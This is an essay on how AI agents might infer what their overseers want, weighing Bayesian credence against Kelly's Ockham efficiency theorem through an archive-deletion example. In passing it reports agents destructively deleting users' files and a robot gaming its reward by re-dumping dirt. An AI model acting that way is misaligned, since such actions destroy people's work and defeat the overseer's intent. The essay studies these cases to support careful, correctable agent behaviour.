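# Fast convergence versus calibrated belief in AI systems that infer what overseers want

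## What it takes to infer an overseer's intent

An AI system that works on someone's behalf has to infer what that person wants, because instructions almost never state it fully. The *overseer* is the person or body whose wishes the system should serve and who can correct it. An *intent hypothesis* is one possible account of what the overseer wants. Even after a request and some feedback, several intent hypotheses usually fit, and the system must still act.

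Two traditions in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and inquiry, bear on how an AI system should infer its overseer's intent and act on it. One recommends choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, because a method that does this changes its answer least often on the way to the truth. The other recommends holding each hypothesis with the confidence the evidence warrants, so that beliefs held at 80% turn out true about 80% of the time, and letting the stakes decide the action. At first glance, the first seems to advise committing early and the second hedging.

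An overseer might tell an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating software, to delete the old files in an archive. This instruction fits several hypotheses about the overseer's intent. The simplest is that the agent should delete all the old files. Others add an exception, such as keeping whatever the legal department needs, the payroll records, or the files on dealings with the press.

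### Why instructions leave intent open

Instructions leave things out partly because a complete instruction would be useless. In image generation, for example, a prompt that specified every object, shadow and texture might need as much detail as the pixels themselves (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*). Good prompts leave most of this detail implicit, but they go wrong when they omit something that matters. What matters depends on the purpose of the image, which the prompt may not state. If someone asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, the wood of the table matters little unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

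People also rely on shared background when they give instructions. *ACCORD* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, observes that they rarely spell out the constraints and procedural details a task requires, because human listeners normally have the context to supply them. An office manager who tells a colleague of ten years to "delete the old files" need not mention the lawsuit that makes some of them important, but an agent that started this morning may not know about it. OpenAI (2025) gives a more extreme example in the April version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

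Some instructions misstate what their author wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up repeatedly. Watching the overseer work does not fully solve the problem, because the same behaviour is generally consistent with many *reward functions*, which assign a number to each course of events according to how much the person wants it. This is true even if the behaviour is perfectly efficient.

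### What counts as evidence

An agent can still learn a good deal, since almost anything the overseer does in response to it carries some information. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats each piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options. It assumes that a person is more likely to choose an option the better it scores on their true reward function, with a parameter for how reliably they choose well. To learn from the choice, the agent needs to know which options the person had and what agent behaviour each option corresponds to. A 2026 paper, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, still models feedback this way.

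Switching off a robot shows how the method works. The person could have let the robot carry on but pressed the button, so they preferred that it stop at that point rather than do whatever it was about to do. A robot that stopped but resumed the same plan the next day would be ignoring that information.

In the archive example, the agent has several kinds of evidence about what the overseer wants. The request makes it very unlikely that the overseer wants nothing deleted, but does little to distinguish between the other hypotheses. A correction ("put that one back, the auditors want it") points to a particular exception. When the overseer approves a batch or picks one of two proposed deletion lists, the hypotheses under which that was a good choice become more likely. The answer to one direct question can resolve an uncertainty that a hundred approvals would leave open. The agent can also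 learn about intent from its surroundings, such as a folder named "litigation hold", even though nobody addressed it to the agent.

Silence is also evidence, and it is stronger when a correction would have been more likely. If the overseer reviews a batch that contains no payroll files and doesn't object, the agent learns very little about payroll. Jeon and colleagues warn that the agent often has to guess which options the person had in mind, and that a wrong guess can distort the inference. An overseer who glances at a list and clicks "approve", for example, may not have been choosing between deletion policies.

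### Bayes' rule and the assistance game

How far a piece of evidence should move the agent is a matter for Bayes' rule. For an intent hypothesis *h* and new evidence *e*,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h), the *prior*, is the agent's confidence in *h* before the evidence arrives. P(e | h), the *likelihood*, is the probability of that evidence if *h* is true. P(e) is the average probability of the evidence over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and dividing by it makes the updated probabilities add up to one. P(h | e), the *posterior*, becomes the prior for the next round. When the agent compares two hypotheses, P(e) cancels, so only the ratio of their likelihoods changes their relative odds. If there is no exception, a batch is certain to pass review without comment, and if there is one, the batch will still probably pass. Each batch that passes without comment therefore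 raises the agent's confidence in "delete them all" only slightly.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the rule to agents that converse with their users. The agent starts with a prior over the user's possible intents. After each message, it multiplies the probability of each intent by the probability that a user with that intent would have sent that message. It treats requests, answers and corrections the same way. Nobody can list every intent that a sentence might express, so a language model proposes a small set of hypotheses and scores how well each fits the conversation. This is a sensible approximation, but it depends on a good list, because no evidence can raise the agent's confidence in an exception that the list omits.

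The *assistance game* models this inference as part of the whole interaction. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter that only the human knows. Both know the prior over that parameter. From the start, the robot aims for the human to do well by the human's own standard, so it has a reason to learn that standard and the human has a reason to teach it. The robot does not adopt the human's tastes, so seeing someone make coffee every morning should not lead it to want coffee. The model assumes that the parameter stays the same throughout, but what real overseers want sometimes changes. Early examples had about ten possible rewards or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with an environment that has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. In the archive, the unknown parameter is which exception the overseer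 has in mind, if any.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game always has an optimal pair of policies, one for each player, that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about the reward. The robot does not need to remember how it formed that belief or choose a single hypothesis at any stage.

### Credence, conjecture and action

"Commit or hedge" covers three separate matters: how confident the agent is, which answer it gives, and what it does.

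*Credence* is degree of belief in a hypothesis, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayes' rule operates on credences, which are usually explained in terms of betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open, and should pay at most 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

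A *conjecture* is the single hypothesis that a method puts forward at a given time, regardless of how much credence the method gives it. *Means-Ends Epistemology* (Schulte 2001) studies methods that output a theory, and distinguishes them from methods that revise degrees of belief. In one example, a physicist is looking for a particle. A natural rule is to conjecture, until an experiment detects the particle, that it does not exist. If it does not exist, the rule gives the right answer from the first day, though never with certainty. An agent that answers "no exception" until a batch contains one follows the same rule.

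An agent can have high credence in a claim without conjecturing it, or conjecture a claim in which it has only modest credence. Someone holding one ticket in a large fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still decline to assert that it will. An agent may put forward "delete them all" because no other single hypothesis does better, even though its credence is not far above one half. Research on inferring rewards from behaviour has used both conjecture and credence. Some early methods found all the reward functions that fit the behaviour and then used a rule of thumb to select one as the estimate, whereas in the assistance game the same constraints shape a belief over the whole set.

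The *action* is what the agent does, and it depends on the stakes as well as on the credence. Horvitz set out the calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). A system estimates the probability that the user has a certain goal, then weighs the value of acting and of not acting, both if the user has that goal and if the user doesn't. It acts when the probability exceeds the threshold at which acting and not acting have equal expected value. Changing the harm from a mistaken action moves the threshold but not the probability. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, add that two predictions with the same probability can deserve different treatment. A home assistant might adjust the lights when it has seen the user's preference many times, but only suggest the change when it is extrapolating from other people's habits, because asking could still teach it something.

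*Commitment* is acting on one intent hypothesis as if the matter were closed. It resembles what philosophers call acceptance. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another. In his example, someone may sincerely believe that a ladder is stable but not accept that it is until they have checked, because a fall could injure them badly. Similarly, an agent might reasonably treat "delete them all" as settled for a batch of twenty files that the overseer is about to look over, but not for the whole archive, even if its credence is the same in both cases.

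### Committing, hedging and asking

An agent that is unsure what its overseer wants has three options: it can commit to one hypothesis, ask the overseer, or *hedge*. Hedging means keeping several hypotheses open, either by doing something acceptable under all of them or by delaying.

Horvitz built a similar choice into LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut waited, opened a dialogue with the user or went ahead, depending on its estimate of what the user wanted and on the benefits and drawbacks of acting. It could also hedge. When it could not determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. The equivalent in the archive would be to delete the files that no plausible exception covers and leave the others alone, or to move everything doubtful into a separate folder.

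Stating an assumption is a less clear case. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI agents that carry out research for a user, sorts their responses to vague requests into three types: asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing the gap. An agent that announces "I am assuming you want everything gone" and then deletes everything has usefully disclosed its guess, but it has still acted on it. The announcement protects the overseer only if they have time to object or can recover the files.

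Asking takes the overseer's time and attention, so whether an agent should ask depends on what would happen if it didn't. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues find that when users can easily correct an agent after it acts, asking first often has no benefit over acting and then accepting the correction. That reasoning fails when the action is irreversible. The archive task includes both correctable and irreversible actions.

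### The archive in numbers

The agent first works through small batches of old files, and the overseer reviews each batch. Mistakes at this stage are easy to fix. The agent must then run one final deletion over the whole archive, with no backup and no way to undo it.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Prior credence that there is no exception | 0.6 |
| Probability that a reviewed batch reveals the exception, if there is one | 0.1 |
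| Cost of a wrong final deletion | 20 |
| Cost of a question that settles the matter | 1 |

The remaining 0.4 of the prior covers all possible exceptions, including legal, payroll and press. If an exception exists, each batch independently has a 0.1 chance of revealing it, and no batch falsely suggests an exception when there is none. A wrong final deletion destroys files the overseer wanted to keep. The penalties are in arbitrary units, so what matters is that a wrong deletion is twenty times as bad as asking the question. Hedging also takes up storage and leaves work undone, to a degree that depends on what the agent holds back.

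The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy, but accidents of this kind do happen. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports a case from November 2026 in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude deleted William Baude's current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. In its own message, the agent attributed the deletion to carelessness, so it probably made a mistake in carrying out the task rather than misreading what Baude wanted. OpenAI treats these as separate risks, and the archive example involves only misreading. Baude recovered his files from Dropbox, but the overseer in the example has no such copy.

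Suppose several batches have gone by without an objection from the overseer. "Delete them all" is still the simplest hypothesis that fits, and the evidence now supports it slightly more. Should the agent settle on it while the reviews are still running, and what would the overseer lose if the agent committed, hedged or asked before the final deletion?

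## Retraction efficiency and the case for the simplest hypothesis

An agent that answers "delete them all" until a review turns up an exception follows Ockham's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. The difficulty is that the agent favours "no exception" before it has seen anything, and would do so whatever the overseer wanted. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, compares relying on the razor to taking the temperature with a thermometer that has no mercury in it. A reading is informative only if it varies with the temperature, and Ockham's razor always points to "simple", however complex the truth is.

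Kelly finds the usual defences of the maxim unsatisfactory. Simple theories are easier to test and often explain more, but an overseer's wishes may be complicated, in which case the simple hypothesis is false. A Bayesian can give simple hypotheses a higher prior, but Kelly considers this circular, since a prior could equally favour complex ones. Simple models also tend to predict better, because they are less likely to fit noise in the data, but good prediction doesn't require a true theory. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2010), in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, give the example of a model that predicts cancer rates accurately from the number of ashtrays but would be useless for predicting the effect of banning them. An agent might likewise predict very well which small batches will pass review and still be wrong about what the overseer wants from the final deletion.

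Kelly's own answer came from getting lost on a trip to Niagara Falls and asking for directions. A resident of a small town sends every lost driver to the same motorway entrance. Drivers who ignore the advice end up on a mountain track, turn round, pass the resident again and take the motorway anyway. The advice helps every driver, although the resident doesn't know where any of them live. Kelly proposes that preferring simplicity helps an inquirer in the same way, by avoiding unnecessary U-turns. A U-turn in inquiry is a *retraction*, which means dropping a conjecture already made. Moving from no answer to an answer doesn't count.

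### Learning in the limit

This idea belongs to formal learning theory, which grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and E. M. Gold in the 1960s. Its basic standard of success is *convergence in the limit*. A method converges if, in every world the background assumptions allow, it eventually settles on the true answer and never changes it. It need not indicate when it has done so. The rule "no exception until one appears" converges in the archive, provided every real exception eventually comes up in a review.

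Like Bayes' rule, the guarantee doesn't help with an exception that is missing from the agent's list. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (2026) gives an exact condition under which a method can eventually stop making prediction errors, but it too assumes that the truth lies in the class under consideration.

Convergence is also a weak standard. An agent could insist on "except press" for the first thousand batches, start following the evidence only after that, and still converge. *The Topology of Statistical Inquiry* (Genin, 2018) traces this complaint to Rudolf Carnap. Hans Reichenbach had defended projecting observed frequencies into the future by arguing that it converges to the true probability if any method does. Carnap replied that infinitely many other rules converge too, so convergence alone can't determine which to use.

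Oliver Schulte and Kelly, and later Clark Glymour, looked for a stricter standard that would constrain a method in the short run. Putnam had already counted changes of mind, or retractions, and computer scientists later used the count to grade problems by difficulty. Schulte and Kelly used it to compare methods on the same problem. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson compare a good method to a fighter jet that may have to zigzag as it chases a target but shouldn't fly loops for show. A retraction also makes more work for an overseer, who has read and approved one account of the deletion policy and must now read another.

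### How complex is an intent hypothesis?

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson build their measure of complexity from *effects*. An effect may take arbitrarily long to appear but, once discovered, stays discovered. In the archive, the three possible effects are the discoveries that the overseer wants the legal files, the payroll files and the press files kept. An *effect set* contains every effect that will ever appear. Three effects give eight possible effect sets, from the empty set to all three, and each corresponds to one intent hypothesis. The theory assumes that inquiry never ends, so for now the reviews can go on indefinitely.

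A *skeptical path* is a sequence of effect sets in which each contains the one before and the correct hypothesis changes at every step. One such path runs from the empty set to {legal} and then to {legal, payroll}. An agent at any point on the path faces the classic problem of induction: everything so far fits the current set, but the next effect could still arrive tomorrow. The *empirical complexity* of an effect set S, given evidence e, is

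c(S | e) = (number of sets in the longest skeptical path that ends in S) − 1

where only sets compatible with e count. If a hypothesis is correct for several effect sets, its complexity is that of the least complex one. Before any objection, "delete them all" has complexity 0, each hypothesis with one exception has complexity 1, and "except legal, payroll and press" has complexity 3. After the overseer objects to the deletion of a legal file, every set without "legal" drops out and the count starts again, so "except legal" now has complexity 0.

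An *Ockham method* outputs either the uniquely simplest hypothesis compatible with the evidence or no answer. A *stalwart method* keeps its conjecture as long as that conjecture remains the uniquely simplest.

The word "uniquely" matters when hypotheses tie. Kelly imagines a machine that emits two kinds of particle. An observer who hears one rattling inside but can't yet tell which kind it is can avoid having to retract a guess by waiting to find out. Similarly, if the overseer says the agent has missed one exception but doesn't say which, three hypotheses tie and an Ockham agent gives no answer until it learns more.

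### The Ockham efficiency theorem

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson compare methods one level of complexity at a time. Method M does at least as well as method M′ at level n if, however often M retracts in a world of complexity n, M′ retracts at least that often in some world of complexity n. When both methods have a finite maximum number of retractions at that level, this means that M's maximum is no greater than that of M′.

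A convergent method is *efficient* if, at every level, it does at least as well as every other convergent method that has given the same answers so far. It is *beaten* if some convergent method with the same past answers does strictly better at every level that contains any worlds. The comparison is limited to methods with the same past answers because an inquirer can only choose what to do from now on.

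Their Theorem 1 takes retractions as the loss and makes four assumptions:

- The question has no *short skeptical paths*, that is, no path that can't be part of a longer one even though a longer path exists elsewhere in the problem.
- Each hypothesis is correct for exactly one effect set.
- The method converges to the truth.
- The method never gives an answer that the evidence has already ruled out.

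Under these assumptions, three properties are equivalent: the method is always Ockham and stalwart, it is always efficient, and it is always unbeaten. A method that ever departs from Ockham's razor or from stalwartness is therefore not always efficient, and it is beaten at some point.

The archive meets the condition on paths because every combination of the three exceptions is possible. It would not if the overseer had announced that the exception is either press alone, or legal with or without payroll. The path that starts and ends at {press} would then be shorter than the path from {legal} to {legal, payroll}. An agent that guesses "except legal" at the outset violates Ockham's razor, since "except press" is equally simple. But if the truth is legal and payroll, the agent retracts at most once, and a patient agent could have to do the same. No rival beats the guesser at every level, so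 the equivalence fails.

The theorem sets no deadline for answering. An agent that gives no answer for fifty batches and then says "delete them all" is just as efficient as one that says so at the start, as long as it eventually answers. Kelly writes, "When you make the leap is up to you." Retraction efficiency governs which answer an agent may give and when it may drop one, but it provides no reason to answer early.

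### The forcing argument

The core of the proof uses an imagined opponent, conventionally called nature, that decides when each effect appears. Nature may show only true evidence but can delay it for any length of time. In the archive, nature chooses the order and timing of the overseer's objections. Nature can proceed as follows against any convergent agent.

1. It reveals no exceptions. If none ever appeared, "delete them all" would be true, so a convergent agent must eventually give that answer. Nature waits until it does.
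2. It reveals the legal exception and nothing more. If nothing else ever appeared, "except legal" would be true, so the agent must eventually say that. This is one retraction.
3. It reveals the payroll exception and waits again, which produces another retraction.
4. It reveals the press exception, which produces a third.

Nature can stop after any step, so for each number n from 0 to 3 there is a world with n exceptions in which the agent retracts at least n times. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove the general version as a lemma. Along any skeptical path, nature can make any convergent method give the corresponding answers in order and hold each one arbitrarily long before the next effect appears.

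A stalwart Ockham agent never does worse than this minimum. It drops an answer only when a new exception means that answer is no longer the simplest. In a world with n exceptions, this happens at most n times, and fewer if two exceptions appear in the same batch. The agent's worst case at each level therefore equals the number of retractions that any agent can be forced to make, so it is efficient.

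Now suppose an agent starts with "except legal", though no review has suggested it. Nature again reveals nothing. The agent must eventually switch to "delete them all", because otherwise it would never find the truth in a world without exceptions. Nature then reveals the legal exception, and the agent must return to its first answer. It has made two retractions, where the Ockham agent needs only one. The same detour adds a retraction at every other level too.

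In this case the agent guessed correctly at first, but it still took a worse route because it abandoned the true hypothesis and had to return to it. This is how Kelly and Mayo-Wilson answer the broken thermometer puzzle. Ockham's razor gives no information about what the overseer wants, but an agent that ignores it risks an avoidable detour.

Stalwartness has a similar justification. Suppose an agent has settled on "delete them all" but withdraws the answer after a quiet week, even though the overseer has raised no objection. That withdrawal counts as a retraction. To converge, the agent must return to the same answer if the silence continues, and nature can then force all the usual retractions as well.

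The proof requires only that a silence of any length be possible under every hypothesis. It doesn't use the 0.6 prior or the 0.1 chance that a batch reveals the exception.

### Worst cases and lucky guesses

The theorem doesn't imply that an Ockham agent does better in every world. The table compares two agents. The first starts with "delete them all" and always follows the razor. The second guesses "except legal", gives up that guess after a long silence, and follows the razor from then on.

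| What the reviews reveal | Retractions by the Ockham agent | Retractions by the guesser |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, ever | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing for a long time, then legal | 1 | 2 |
| Nothing for a long time, then legal, then payroll | 2 | 3 |
| Legal in the very next batch, then nothing | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the guesser is lucky because it sees the evidence for the legal exception before it stops believing in the exception. A method *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every world and better in some, so this row shows that the Ockham agent doesn't dominate the guesser. The Ockham agent's advantage is in the worst case at each level of complexity.

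Kelly and Mayo-Wilson need the levels because, in many problems, we can't distinguish methods by their overall worst case any better than by convergence. A scientist looking for the right polynomial to fit a curve may have to move to a higher degree any number of times, so every method has an infinite worst case. Computer scientists solve the same problem by comparing algorithms' running times on inputs of equal length. When at most three exceptions can occur, the overall worst case is finite, with three retractions for the Ockham agent and four for the guesser.

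Kelly's theorem concerns the worst case, and Fitzpatrick (2013) points out in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* that Kelly makes no claim about the expected number of retractions. An agent that works for a law firm in the middle of a trial has good reason to expect a legal exception, and it might well retract less often, on average, if it started with "except legal". The theorem compares policies without assigning any probability to the worlds in which they operate, so it doesn't show how likely the bad cases are. It also doesn't show that the simplest hypothesis is likely to be true, and whether it can justify confidence in that hypothesis is a separate question.

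The definition of complexity takes account of which effects may occur together, but not of what the agent knows about their timing or order. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson note that if one effect always follows immediately after another, the two ought to count as one. For example, if an overseer who objects about payroll always brings up press immediately afterward, counting these as two steps exaggerates how many times the agent might have to change its answer.

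### Late retractions, errors and random answers

Theorem 1 gives an agent a reason to follow the razor from the start, but no reason to return to it after a lapse. Suppose the agent has already guessed "except legal". It retracts once whether it goes back to "delete them all" now or waits until the evidence forces it to, so waiting adds no retractions.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson therefore also consider when each retraction occurs, and treat earlier retractions as better. They argue that even a true belief isn't yet knowledge if further true evidence could force someone to give it up, so an inquirer who has made the necessary retractions is closer to knowledge. Economists, by contrast, usually prefer to postpone a loss. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson ignore surplus retractions when they compare times, so that a method can't gain credit for an unnecessary early change of mind.

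When the loss is retraction times, Theorem 2 applies from any point in the inquiry onward. It still requires convergence and the absence of short skeptical paths, but drops the other two assumptions. From that point on, an agent is Ockham and stalwart exactly when it is efficient, and exactly when it is unbeaten. The agent with the unfounded guess should give it up at once. This also helps the overseer, who would rather learn of a change in the deletion policy after two batches than after two hundred.

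Errors fit the theory less well. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson count one error for each stage at which a method gives a false answer. In a world of complexity 0, an Ockham method makes no errors, while a method that violates the razor makes at least one in some such world. At every higher level of complexity, the worst-case number of errors is infinite for every convergent method. For example, once the agent answers "delete them all", the legal exception can stay hidden for ten thousand batches while the agent repeats that answer, which is wrong every time.

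Theorem 3 adds errors to the comparison without changing its result. A method now counts as better only if it does at least as well on every loss considered and strictly better on at least one. The equivalence in Theorem 1 still holds as long as the losses include retractions or retraction times, and the one in Theorem 2 as long as they include retraction times. Counting errors adds little to the argument. This is a serious limitation for the archive, because the overseer loses files when the agent acts on a wrong answer, and the theorem does not bound how long a wrong answer can last.

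Theorem 4 extends the earlier results to randomised methods, using either the expected number of retractions or *retractions in chance*, the sum of every drop in the probability that the method gives a particular answer. Randomised methods need checking because answering at random can be an advantage in some settings. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always makes the same move can lose every round, while one who picks at random can't be exploited. The extension also has some practical interest because language models usually produce their answers by random sampling.

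Randomising doesn't help here. A randomised method that converges must eventually give the right answer with probability as close to 1 as one likes. If the next exception arrives only after the probability of "delete them all" has risen that far, the argument proceeds as before. Flipping a coin makes things worse. Suppose that before each report the agent flips a fair coin to decide whether to say "delete them all" or give no answer. Each flip after the first has a one in four chance of withdrawing an answer the agent has just given. Over 41 quiet batches, that adds up to ten expected retractions, whereas a stalwart agent makes none.

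### Does simplicity depend on language?

"Delete them all" may seem simple only because it is short in English. The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a test for this worry. Call an emerald *grue* if it is first observed before some future time t and is green, or if it is not observed before t and is blue. Every green emerald found so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Calling the green hypothesis more uniform doesn't settle the matter, because a speaker who also has the word *bleen*, which swaps the two colours, can describe a world of green emeralds as one in which emeralds are grue up to t and bleen afterwards.

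Fitzpatrick works through the case using Schulte's analysis. Suppose that either all emeralds are green or all are grue for some unknown switching time t. An Ockham method outputs "green" until a blue emerald turns up, then outputs "grue" with that date as t, so it retracts at most once. A rival method starts with "grue" and a switch in 2050. If green emeralds keep appearing after 2050, the rival must eventually change its output to "green", and a blue emerald might still turn up later and force a second retraction. If the switch does come in 2050, the rival never retracts, like the lucky guesser in the archive.

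The difference lies in what evidence can refute. A green emerald in 2051 rules out a switch in 2050, but no run of green emeralds, however long, rules out every later switch. This is true whatever words we use, so Kelly calls this notion of simplicity "grue-proof" and contrasts it with measures based on the length of a description or a computer program. The length of the shortest program for a given string depends on the programming language. Switching between two given languages changes that length by at most a fixed amount, but the amount can be large enough to reverse any particular ranking.

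The same trick works with the archive. If "spent" means "old and not legal", then "delete everything spent" becomes the short instruction, and "delete all old files" becomes "delete everything spent and the old legal files". An agent that preferred the shorter sentence would change its conjecture along with the vocabulary, but an agent that counts possible retractions would not, because an objection to deleting a legal file refutes the same hypothesis in either vocabulary.

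This kind of simplicity depends on the question and on the evidence available. Suppose that the overseer never objects but occasionally grants a permission, such as "the payroll files can go too", and may do so at any time. The effects are now permissions, and the simplest hypothesis compatible with silence is that the agent may delete nothing. Whether Ockham's razor favours deleting everything or keeping everything therefore depends on whether the overseer steers the agent by objecting or by permitting.

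If the agent can ask the overseer a question and get a prompt, correct answer, the relevant effect can no longer take arbitrarily long to appear, and an agent that waits for the answer needs no retractions.

### When the evidence is noisy

Real overseers click "approve" without looking, and sometimes object by mistake, so a single objection to deleting a legal file no longer proves that legal files are an exception. Suppose mistaken objections occur at a known, low rate, and the agent wants to know whether the overseer objects to deleting legal files more often than that. Any finite record of objections is possible under either answer, so the evidence never strictly refutes either one. For this reason, the philosopher Elliott Sober has doubted that the case for Ockham's razor carries over to statistics, and Genin accepts that the worry is fair.

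Kelly's early suggestion was to look at which answer a method *probably* gives at each sample size. The Bayes information criterion, a formula that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each adjustable quantity, behaves in line with the theory, moving from simpler answers to more complex ones as the sample grows. Kelly uses it to judge which of two unknown averages differ from zero, when the true values are 0.05 and 0.005. It tends to favour the answer that both are zero at about 200 observations, that only one is nonzero at about 30,000, and that both are nonzero once the sample reaches the millions.

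Kelly and Mayo-Wilson sketch a forcing argument for testing whether an average is zero. If the true average is exactly zero, a convergent test must eventually accept zero with high probability. At that sample size, it must also accept zero with high probability when the true average is very close to zero, since the data look almost the same. In that second case, it must change its answer once it has enough further data. A complication, which they credit to Hanti Lin, is that for some true values the chance of accepting zero may hover around one half over arbitrarily many sample sizes, so the expected number of retractions may have no limit. They consider retractions in chance more promising, and expect that statistical methods can satisfy Ockham's razor only approximately.

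Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, supply the missing notion of refutation. They call a hypothesis *verifiable in chance* if, for any tolerance above zero, some method meets two conditions. The method converges to the hypothesis when it is true, and when it is false, the probability that the method asserts it is no greater than the tolerance at each sample size. A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable. "This coin is exactly fair" is refutable but not verifiable, because a coin with a tiny bias produces nearly the same results. The same is true of "The overseer objects at exactly the stray rate", which makes it the statistical counterpart of "delete them all". Genin and Kelly prove that, under mild conditions, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets of the *weak topology*, a standard way to define when probability distributions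 are close.

Genin then defines simplicity without a prior list of effects. Hypothesis A is simpler than hypothesis B if A includes a possibility in which B is false but the evidence would never refute B. Kevin Kelly's staff page at Carnegie Mellon University lists a 2014 talk by Kelly, Genin and Lin on a topological theory of simplicity of this kind. Genin and Kelly also moved from counting retractions to ruling out *cycles*, in which a method gives an answer, switches to an incompatible one and later returns to the first. The guesser in the archive goes through such a cycle.

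For statistical data, Genin limits backsliding instead of counting retractions. A convergent method is *α-progressive* if its probability of giving the true answer never falls by more than α as the sample grows. Common statistical tests can fail this standard. Genin's *Dissertation Abstract* describes a hypothetical drug trial with 100 patients that has a better than 50% chance of detecting a real benefit, followed by a larger replication with 150 patients that has only a 40% chance.

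Genin proves that if the possible answers can be put in a sequence that respects their order of simplicity, an α-progressive method exists for every α above zero. Genin also proves that every α-progressive method satisfies a probabilistic form of Ockham's razor, in which the chance of giving an answer more complex than the truth is at most α.

The proof of the second result resembles the forcing argument. Suppose that α is 0.05, that the overseer has no legal exception, and that the agent has a 30% chance of saying "except legal" after 100 batches. Because the agent converges, that chance must fall almost to zero after enough batches. Now suppose a second overseer does want the legal files kept but objects only very slightly more often than the stray rate. The evidence from the two overseers looks nearly the same at both points, so with the second overseer the agent's chance of giving the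 right answer also falls from about 30% to almost zero, far more than α allows.

The statistical theory therefore keeps a looser preference for simplicity, under which the agent may sometimes give an over-complex answer as long as the chance of this stays small. Like the original theorem, the theory doesn't limit how long the agent can take to find a real exception. However many batches the overseer is prepared to review, a real preference for keeping the legal files could be so weak that a convergent, α-progressive agent would probably still miss it.

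## Whether retraction efficiency justifies belief or action

It is easy to read the Ockham efficiency theorem as advice to settle early. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, summarises the result in a way that encourages this: a method is efficient exactly when it always picks the simplest theory that fits the evidence and keeps it for as long as it stays simplest. In the archive, that sounds like an instruction to answer "delete them all" today. Spelled out, the argument for early commitment runs as follows:

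1. Conjecturing the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence keeps retractions to a minimum.
2. Retractions are what matters when an agent works out what its overseer wants.
3. So the agent should adopt the simplest hypothesis now.
4. So the agent should act on it.

This argument is a reconstruction, since Kelly writes about scientists choosing theories, not agents deleting files. But anyone who wants to use the theorem to justify early commitment needs a similar argument.

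### Does the worst case matter?

Simplicity minimises retractions in the worst case, at each level of complexity, when nature is modelled as an opponent that chooses how long to hide each exception. A commenter on *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that the rules of the game and a maximally adversarial nature look tailor-made for Ockham's razor to win, and so offer little guidance in ordinary settings. Inferring what an overseer wants is an ordinary setting, because someone who wants the legal files kept will usually say so when a legal file appears on the list, and has no reason to wait until the agent has committed itself.

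The post's author replies that Kelly wants to know in what sense the razor works, and that worst-case efficiency is an answer that doesn't assume a prior biased toward simplicity. Assuming a less adversarial nature would bring a prior back in. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson note that if nature chose worlds at random, the probabilities of its choices could be read as the scientist's own prior. No prior is neutral. An agent that splits its credence evenly between "no exception" and "some exception" gives the first a credence of 0.5, but one that splits it evenly among the eight possible combinations of exceptions gives the same hypothesis 0.125. Kelly argues that Bayesians must therefore adopt some bias, whereas a worst-case argument treats every world and every theory alike.

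This is a good reply if the aim is to explain the razor without circularity. It is less helpful to the archive agent, which already has a prior and an estimate of how often reviews reveal exceptions, because a worst-case analysis uses neither. The adversary represents a real danger, since an exception can stay hidden for a long time even if nobody is hiding it. For example, the payroll files might all sit in one folder that the reviews reach last. But the agent also needs to know how likely that is, which a worst-case analysis doesn't estimate.

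### What the count of retractions leaves out

Kelly argues by induction that changes of mind matter to knowledge, against some philosophers who call them "merely pragmatic", a matter of convenience unrelated to truth or knowledge. To verify a claim is to have a method that reaches the truth with at most one change of mind, answering "no" until the proof arrives and then switching to "yes". Everyone agrees that it matters to knowledge whether we can verify something. So it matters whether we are one change of mind away from the truth, and by the same reasoning whether we are two or three away.

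Kelly also points out that scientific institutions disapprove of retracted articles. They can't tell in advance which scientists are wrong, so they penalise retractions, a visible sign that something went wrong. An overseer who can't inspect an agent's reasoning is in a similar position. If the agent reports "delete them all" on Monday and "all except legal" on Thursday, the overseer may trust Friday's report less.

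These arguments show that retractions matter, but not that only retractions matter or that they all matter equally. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson's loss function assigns 1 to each stage at which a method retracts and 0 to every other stage, so correcting an unread draft counts the same as overturning a policy that the overseer has already announced to three departments. Their second measure records when a retraction happens, but not how much damage it does.

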